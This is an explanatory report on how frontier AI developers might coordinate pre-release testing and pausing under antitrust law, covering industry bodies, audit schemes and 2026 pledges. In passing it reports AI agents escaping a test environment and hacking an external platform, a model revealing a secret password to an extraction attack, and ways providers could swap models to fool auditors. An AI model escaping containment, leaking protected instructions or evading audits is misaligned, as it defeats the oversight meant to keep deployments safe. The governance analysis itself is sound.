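Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month as the first White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had the same six members in mid-2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. Even if the members agreed on a minimum amount of testing, at least one large competitor could still undercut them.

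The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit funded by its members' fees, and members' representatives oversee its executive director, Chris Meserole, according to its *Our mission* page. It is small, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one board member from each member company. Four of the six have jobs in policy or public affairs, so they probably don't decide when their companies release models. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but when it was founded, Fortune (2023) quoted Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer, as saying that any organization's attempt to influence policymaking could be considered lobbying.

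The Forum's closest thing to a rule on testing is a condition for joining. According to a 2024 copy of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it assesses the safety of its models throughout their life and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment." The conditions don't specify how much testing is enough or which findings should cause a delay, and they include no penalty for a member that later tests less.

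Wang and colleagues found that all six Forum members scored higher than the other ten companies, averaging 74% against about 40%. Membership may have made them more careful, but the Forum only admits companies that already document their safety work, which may also explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues also gave seven companies a point for sharing information about risks, largely because those companies belonged to the Forum.

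Much of the Forum's published work is about how to test. It has issued early best practices for safety evaluations, a classification of pre-deployment tests, and technical reports on assessing capabilities and using outside assessors. In a May 2025 brief, it described an emerging consensus on a threshold for biological risk, the point at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum also supports the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million program that paid for the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's 322 questions measure whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses.

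The Frontier Model Forum's latest project is a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Assessors rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes the scale, which is open for public comment until December 21, 2026.

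An agreement not to undercut one another on safety testing would need shared tools like these, but no member has to run the virology test before releasing a model or hold a model back because of its score. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

### What the members tell each other

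In March 2025, all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as new jailbreaks
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern," such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons or act autonomously

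Frontier Model Forum members share information voluntarily and only with one another. By February 2026, they had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

Sharing safety findings could make short tests less dangerous. If one company warns another about a jailbreak, the other can check for it on the first day of testing instead of spending weeks finding it. But a company could also use its rivals' findings as a reason to do less testing of its own.

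The three categories do not include how long a member tested a model, which tests it skipped or when it plans to release the model. A company would need to know the first two to match its rivals' testing. It may instead learn how far their models have advanced, because a warning about a dangerous capability reveals that some developer's model has it. In theoretical models of the race, knowing this can make developers either more careful or less careful.

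The Forum has published only a description of the agreement. A commenter who tried to look into it complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that, without the full text, it was impossible to tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

There is no known public evidence that members have discussed minimum testing or release timing at the Forum. Its annual report and information-sharing announcements mention neither subject. Members could have discussed them privately, but the legal concerns the Forum has disclosed make this less likely.

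The Forum spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what members could share, and describes the result as "narrowly scoped." In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer protections for companies that share information. The following month, its director asked a congressional subcommittee for clear guidance on what security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

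His main example was adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's without permission. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information to help detect it, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Just Security quotes Meserole as testifying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

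All the members have an interest in stopping distillation, and they could do a good deal about it without holding back any of their own products. If their lawyers were nervous about discussing this, they are unlikely to have approved talks about delaying releases, which come much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

But the law may not be the only obstacle. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central reason why developers don't work together to allow enough time to vet new models, though it accepts that competition and personal rivalries may play a part. Its authors also had a stake in the argument, since they had advised on a bill that would loosen the law. A company that doesn't want to promise its rivals more testing has a strong incentive to blame antitrust law.

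### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic published its results on OpenAI's models separately. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards so that these would not interfere with the tests.

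In one test, OpenAI put a secret password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it, for instance by asking for a poem whose first letters spelled it out. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In one case from a harder version, Opus 4 recognized the attack but still revealed the password.

The Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models make things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more false answers. o3 and Sonnet 4 did best on tests for scheming. Anthropic found that OpenAI's models had room for improvement in several areas, and OpenAI said these areas largely matched its own research priorities.

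OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact comparison. Each company knew its own models better, and red-teamers had originally designed some of the attacks to work on OpenAI's models. Still, each company saw how its models performed on tests it hadn't written, which is a good way to find blind spots.

The exercise couldn't have delayed a release, because customers were already using the models. OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-5, in early August and published the findings on August 27. It did not promise in its report to let Anthropic test future models before their release.

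OpenAI did not explain why the companies tested only released models. Felstead suggests they may have feared that working together on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Simpler explanations are that OpenAI could test the Claude models through a public interface, as any customer could, and that early access to an unreleased model would have shown each company what its rival was about to sell.

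### An alliance around an unreleased model

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave a competitor access to an unreleased model. The model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of security flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers would use it to cripple critical infrastructure, so it withheld the model from the public and formed Project Glasswing, an alliance of more than 40 companies that could use a preview version to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The alliance included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, but not OpenAI or Meta.

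Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a competition policy publication, that the alliance might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements in restraint of trade. The partners share technical information, and a court might also see their exclusion of everyone else as a joint refusal to deal. Google could fix its browser before smaller competitors had a chance to examine theirs. Singh also reported that some critics considered the talk of danger a marketing gimmick. Meserole, however, told Congress that Glasswing was a good example of helping defenders.

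Glasswing involved closer cooperation than the 2025 exercise, because Anthropic's partners worked with a model that was not on the market. It also suggests that developers with a strong enough reason will sometimes cooperate despite legal uncertainty. But the partners were obliged to use Mythos only for defense, and Singh describes no promise about how they would test or release their own models. Anthropic alone decided to hold Mythos back. Under the terms Singh describes, Google could use Mythos to secure its browser and still test its own next model as briefly as it liked.

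## How could an agreement on testing be written so that each side could trust it?

To keep one another from cutting tests short, developers would have to agree on when to hold a model back, and each would need a way to check on the others. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls a 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett the most developed proposal for a pause. Under their scheme, coordinated pausing, when one model fails a safety test, several developers stop work on similar models.

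### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Felstead describes five steps:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop work on similar models and hold back related research.
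4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that one company's new model can break into a hospital's network without help. If that company stopped alone, it would fall behind its rivals because it had tested properly. Under the scheme, its rivals would stop too, so finding a danger would put it at much less of a disadvantage.

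But these steps don't specify how thoroughly a developer must test, and a company that tests superficially will rarely have to pause. A lot also depends on how "similar" is defined. A rival with a slightly weaker model could argue that the two models are not similar and use the pause to catch up. If "similar" covered every large model, a faulty test at one company could stop the whole industry. The investigation would presumably expose a false alarm, but everyone would have lost time by then. Rivals also learn from the notice that a capability is within reach, which may be why developers have to hold back related research.

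Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in who can make a developer pause. With voluntary pausing, developers promise nothing and face only public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk, but the public can't pressure a company without knowing that its model failed, and the company may be the only one that knows.

In a pausing agreement, developers contract with each other to have a third party run the tests, to notify the other signatories of a failure, and to pause until certain safety thresholds are met. This version is the most exposed to antitrust law.

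With a mutual auditor, developers sign separate contracts with the same outside body, and each agrees to pause when the auditor reports a failure in any of their models. Rivals don't have to send each other test results, and the auditor holds them all to the same standard. This depends heavily on the auditor's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. The legal risk is somewhat lower than with a contract directly between developers, but Felstead points out that the notices, checks and penalties that make any pause effective also help to prove that an agreement exists.

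In the last version, the law requires developers to pause. Such a law would bind companies that refuse to sign an agreement, and obeying it would not violate antitrust law, but a legislature would have to pass it first.

### Weeks, tests or thresholds

Coordinated pausing mainly governs what happens after a failed test. An agreement against undercutting also has to settle how much testing comes first.

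A minimum number of weeks is the easiest term to check, because the auditor needs only two dates, but it is also easy to game. A company could give testers an unfinished model and keep training it, so that the testers spend the whole period on a weaker model than customers will get. It could assign two testers and very little computing power. It could also call a new model an update and claim that last year's tests cover it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that a name is not enough to identify a model, because a safety claim applies to one particular configuration, and the provider can change the configuration and keep the name. A better identifier is a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes whenever the weights change.

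If the agreement instead names a set of tests, a company can't comply just by waiting out a set period. But it could train its model on the test questions, or ask each question once when a determined attacker would try hundreds of times. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train on them, and an auditor that runs the tests itself can prevent the company from testing too lightly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming results on measures the company picked. A fixed list also goes out of date as models acquire abilities that nobody thought to test. And if the agreement requires a company only to complete the tests, the company could fail all of them, file the results and release the model.

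Under a threshold rule, a developer keeps a model inside the company until tests show that it is below a set level of danger or that its safeguards are adequate. This wastes the least time, since a harmless model could be released within days. But test results are often inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 either that a model had set off an early warning or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. OpenAI was in the same position with Astra in August 2026. If an inconclusive result allows release, companies gain by testing less, because a short test is less likely to find clear evidence of danger. If it blocks release, a safe model could wait indefinitely.

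Loose wording in developers' own policies leaves them room to avoid halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they commit to halting when their safety measures fall short. The top four got 50%, and the other eight got 25% or less. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system." Meta would stop if a model could "uniquely enable" a threat, but no model would meet that condition once a rival had released an equally dangerous one.

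The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors a limit on risk itself, estimated by outside assessors. Its example is a rule that companies must cause less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company could not evade this rule by renaming a model. But two honest assessors could easily reach very different estimates, and the AI Futures Project concedes that the idea needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out competently.

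A company can do nothing during a waiting period or ignore a failed test, so a careful agreement would combine all three terms. The categories of promises in *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, could serve as a checklist for drafting such an agreement. They are what a company will test; when it must test and what result crosses the threshold; how it will test; which outsiders take part; what it will publish; and what each result obliges it to do.

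### An eight-week agreement among three developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented frontier developers, and the figures in their agreement are also invented. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In this agreement, finishing a new model triggers the wait. The wait ends once eight weeks have passed, the listed tests are complete and the result is below the danger threshold. If the result is inconclusive, the auditor can add four weeks once, and then a panel of three people with no ties to the developers has to decide. The panel also rules on breaches, using facts that the auditor collects.

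| Issue | Term |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model, whatever its name, that scores at least 3 points above the developer's last approved model on the auditor's secret 100-point test, or that has had over 10% more training. Smaller updates get a one-week check. |
| Start of the clock | The day the auditor has working access to the finished model and records its fingerprint |
| What the auditor receives | The model, its training records, all test results and interviews with staff |
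| What rivals learn | After a release, that the model completed its tests. Before it, only urgent warnings of a danger, without the developer's name. |
| Emergencies | If the auditor consents, up to 50 organizations may use the model for 30 days to deal with a serious threat. General release still has to wait. |
| An outsider releases first | If the outsider's model is as capable, the panel may cut the minimum to five weeks for all three developers. The list of tests stays the same. |
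| Penalty | $150 million for each week skipped, out of a $1.2 billion deposit from each developer |
| End date | After 18 months, with a review every six |

Fixing a fault found in testing can change the model's weights and therefore its fingerprint. If each fix added another eight weeks, Birch would have a reason to leave faults unfixed. A fix made purely for safety therefore needs only a two-week retest, while training that makes the model more capable restarts the full eight weeks.

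The auditor does not tell Alder when Birch's clock starts, because Alder could then work out Birch's earliest release date. Rivals' launch dates are sensitive under antitrust law, and in some models of the race a leader takes more risks when it knows a rival is close. This secrecy is limited, though, because with only three members, Alder knows that any anonymous warning it receives is about a model from Birch or Cedar.

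The emergency clause is for cases like Anthropic's Project Glasswing. The limits on users and days are there to stop a developer from passing off an ordinary launch as an emergency.

The clause on outsiders is a compromise. If the agreement never relaxed its testing requirements in response to outsiders, the members would probably abandon it once an outsider overtook them. But if an outsider's release ended the agreement automatically, the least careful company in the industry would decide how long everyone tests.

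To see whether the penalty is large enough, suppose each week of early sales is worth $100 million. A developer that skips seven weeks gains $700 million and risks a penalty of $1.05 billion. Cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below 700/1,050, or two thirds. If an early launch also won a lasting lead worth several billion dollars, cheating would pay even if detection were certain. The penalty money goes to independent safety research, so Alder and Birch don't profit from accusing Cedar.

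The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, sets no penalties, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In that paper's model of the race, a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyzes pauses between rival states, gives one reason for a short term. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a state that secretly resumes work can reach the level at which development stopped, and the less time the other state has to react. Alder, Birch and Cedar are not pausing development, but they have a related problem. The faster models improve, the more a cheater gains from each week of testing it skips, so a penalty that was large enough at the start may be too small a year later.

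### A breach, from detection to penalty

In the tenth month, Cedar has a strong new model and hears that Alder is about to launch one. Cedar sends the auditor a lightly retrained version of its current model, Cedar 4, and registers it as a small update. The retrained version passes the one-week check, and Cedar then sells the strong new model as Cedar 4.1.

The auditor regularly tests the models that the three companies offer to the public. In the second week after the launch, Cedar 4.1 scores 9 points higher than the version that passed the check. Cedar says it now lets the model work longer on each answer. That can raise scores without new training, so the auditor has reason to be suspicious but no proof. In the third week, a Cedar engineer reports through a confidential channel that the company is running a different model. The auditor inspects Cedar's servers without notice, computes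 the fingerprint of the model there and finds that it doesn't match the registered one.

Cedar has five working days to respond. It argues that the new model is an update because it grew out of Cedar 4. The panel rejects this argument because the agreement defines an update by capability and amount of training. At the end of the fifth week, the panel rules that Cedar skipped seven of the eight weeks. Cedar must withdraw the model at once and put it through the full eight weeks before selling it again. It also loses $1.05 billion of its deposit, compared with the $500 million it made from five weeks of early sales.

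Alder and Birch learn that Cedar broke the agreement, how many weeks short its testing fell, and which tests it missed, but nothing about how Cedar built the model. They may not shorten their own tests in response. If Cedar refuses to withdraw the model, either of them can leave on 30 days' notice, and the agreement would probably collapse. Even if Cedar withdraws it, the public will have spent five weeks using a model that nobody had fully tested.

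### What an auditor can check today

An employee and an inspection exposed Cedar, and the real methods that are most ready to use also depend on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check on each other, including whether a model has passed certain tests before wide release. Three depend on hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Cheats could probably get around all three until engineers solve a long list of problems. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

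*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods, several of which would suit a contract between companies. One is to pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. At 10%, Cedar's engineer would receive $105 million. Another is to require regular signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions, so that several people would have to agree to lie. Auditors could also work inside a company full time, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls such embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

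A promise to delay a public release is easier to verify than a promise to stop development, because a release is hard to hide. Coordinated pausing requires both promises. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable, although ideas often need larger, more visible experiments before they are useful at the frontier. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but the checks needed to verify this don't yet exist.

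Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that customers are getting the model the auditor tested. A provider can send only some requests to a substitute, or recognize test questions and have the approved model answer them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that lets users reliably catch a determined provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that methods that rely only on a model's outputs still often give limited protection.

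Secure hardware could make test results easier to trust. In the design from *Attestable Audits* (2025), the tests run in a sealed part of a processor that keeps the model's weights and the test questions confidential. The processor issues the results with a fingerprint of the weights, and users later receive proof that the model answering them is the one that was tested. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes mathematical proofs that would expose a swapped model with high probability. Both methods need the provider's cooperation, so the agreement would have to require it.

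Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. They say physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. Companies that have agreed to let an auditor into their buildings should be easier to check than hostile governments.

Still, an auditor today could not assure Alder that Cedar is hiding nothing. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and the best current audits reach only the lowest. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two is feasible yet. An audit's findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, when a company changes its model or the software around it.

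Even perfect compliance would not prove that the tests measure the right things. Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluating models as still in its early stages, and Baker and colleagues caution that a verified technical rule may not achieve its purpose. With the auditor's help, Alder could confirm today that Cedar waited eight weeks and completed every test on the list. Alder would find it much harder to learn whether Cedar's testers had seriously tried to get the model to do something dangerous.

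## What did the companies ask for when they proposed to slow development together?

Two researchers first proposed coordinated pausing, and in 2026 frontier developers began asking for something similar. Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause in February. On June 4, in the essay *When AI builds itself*, it said it expected to slow down or stop if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

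Anthropic worried mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Its model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. A new model could then be ready before anyone had finished testing the last one. But Anthropic's offer to slow development did not oblige it to do anything until someone found a way to verify a pause.

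### The July petition

On July 28, employees of the leading companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier." The early signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They signed as individuals, so the petition did not commit their employers to anything, though Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

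The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier," as quoted by the AI Futures Project. The request was modest, since the government could have granted it in full without slowing any training run.

Many critics replied that people who build AI could just stop. The signatories had already written that competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, the collective action problem that Askell and her coauthors described in 2019. The AI Daily Brief made a better objection, that the signatories included chief scientists and a chief executive who could have proposed a date, a first draft of the criteria or a coalition of companies, but proposed none of these.

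### Amodei's three steps

Amodei was more specific in his September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation. His other reason for slowing down was a July security incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

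Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause then would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. If a slowdown gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on making models behave as intended, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

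He used "pacing" to mean "ensuring companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models," with outside evaluators confirming that they had done so. He did not propose to halt training. His proposal comes close to a non-undercutting agreement, which also needs a shared idea of how much testing is enough and someone to check that each company does it. But "adequate time" could mean a number of weeks, a list of tests or a danger threshold, so companies could comply with very different amounts of testing.

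Amodei set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress."
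3. **Global coordination.** The US and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic adopted the first step alone and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. The second step depends on the whole industry. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman* that Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk.

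An agreement not to undercut one another on testing would belong to the second step, which combines common safety standards with a limit on the rate of progress. Under common standards, every company would have to do the same checks, but one that worked faster could still release its model sooner. A limit on the rate of progress would hold back even a company that had passed every check. Such a limit is much closer to an output restriction, so it is the more obvious reason to want a waiver.

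The first step makes the second easier. An evaluator inside each company could give companies some of the information about their rivals that makes restraint worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A company can also let evaluators in without waiting for the others.

### Endorsements and private talks

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI through its SpaceXAI business, quickly embraced the essay, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The blogger Rod Trent wrote that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed within hours (Trent 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Trent's account is secondhand, but it fits what Hassabis said in January about a pause if every competitor joined. There is no known reply from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

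An endorsement of this kind creates no duty to a rival. Musk, for example, could agree that the industry should slow down and still release his next model as soon as it was ready. The statements are nevertheless the subject of a lawsuit.

On September 14, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. Constantin reported that, as a first measure, OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Altman explained that older policies, including OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, had focused on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development.

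The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, told reporters in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, which means the talks began before Amodei's essay. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as an example of companies that help each other with safety. Spokespeople for Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment, so the only public account of the talks is OpenAI's. It doesn't cover whether the three companies discussed how long to test a model or when to release one.

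Lehane's comparison with airlines supports sharing safety information better than it supports slowing down together. Airlines can pool reports of near misses and still compete for passengers, but they would need much more legal protection to agree to fly less. Similarly, developers take less legal risk by warning each other about a dangerous capability than by agreeing to delay their models.

This may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree about the waiver. Altman was talking about starting work on safety, and OpenAI can write a safety case without anyone's permission. Amodei wanted permission for rivals to slow down together. OpenAI's position is consistent if its talks were about information and standards, but would be harder to defend if the talks covered the pace of development.

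Lehane was also in Washington to meet lawmakers. He said that OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks: "Whatever we can get through." One framework it favored came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Two senators had separately proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing safety information. But Claims Journal described the odds of Congress passing anything before the end of the year as slim, and on September 14 President Trump mocked the push to slow down and called existential fears about AI "a hoax."

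Other critics distrusted the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

### What six companies signed at the White House

On September 29, two weeks after calling those fears a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. The six companies include SpaceX, whose AI business is outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are both Forum members.

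According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of controls. The first is a set of controls on the models themselves, which monitor their capabilities and behavior during training and after release. The second is an internal team that checks that these controls work, and the third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

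A company could set up all four layers without speaking to a competitor. In the joint part of the accord, the signatories promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Those meetings could in principle produce a common minimum for pre-deployment testing, but the signatories have not promised one.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei stressed that it was only "a start," according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Huang said at the signing that "Trust and innovation are not in conflict," which doesn't address whether to slow down. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

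The accord had no dates at first. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists as follows:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
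| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The dates make it easier to notice when a company falls behind, which was hard under the White House commitments of 2023. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The January standards are internal, so each of the six companies could set a different minimum. The last item is only an aim. A developer could meet every deadline and still give its next model only a few days of testing.

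### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic began carrying out its own first step by giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

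These arrangements go further than the accord's requirement to hire an auditor, because an outside evaluator who is always present can see how a company trains and tests a model, not just the results it chooses to share. The evaluator might notice if a manager cut a test short to launch before a rival.

METR now works inside two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, under separate agreements, much like the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. But neither company is known to have promised to pause when the other's model fails a test. If METR found that a new OpenAI model was dangerous, Anthropic would have no duty to hold back a similar one. The evaluators might not even be free to tell Anthropic, since they learn confidential information about both companies.

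### Anthropic's training delay

In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would apply to every frontier developer. He based it on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced several steps Anthropic would take without waiting for the law or for its rivals.

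The most prominent measure was Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment, and better security against theft of the model's weights, than the company had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

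The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues, so the new model will start training later but presumably with methods improved in the meantime.

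Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect. The estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic's staff use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, that could help a good deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But a later start to training does not mean customers will get a model that Anthropic has tested for longer.

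Two of Anthropic's other measures have more to do with testing. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, in effect a threshold rule for itself. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Testers could use that time to look for problems before Anthropic uses the model to help build its successor.

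The AI Futures Project expects this short wait to delay AI progress more than the longer training delay would, because the wait recurs with each new model. It estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come a median of about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for his proposed law. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

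All these measures apply only to Anthropic, which can end them on its own. They are still a change from its reasoning in February, because this time Anthropic accepted a delay without a promise from OpenAI or Google to do the same. But it did not commit to delaying later training runs, so this delay is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes for a year or two and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects many years to be necessary and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US negotiates with China. Even a year or two is a problem if only American companies slow down, since Amodei estimates that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project replies that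 an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal.

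## When does a public promise become an illegal agreement?

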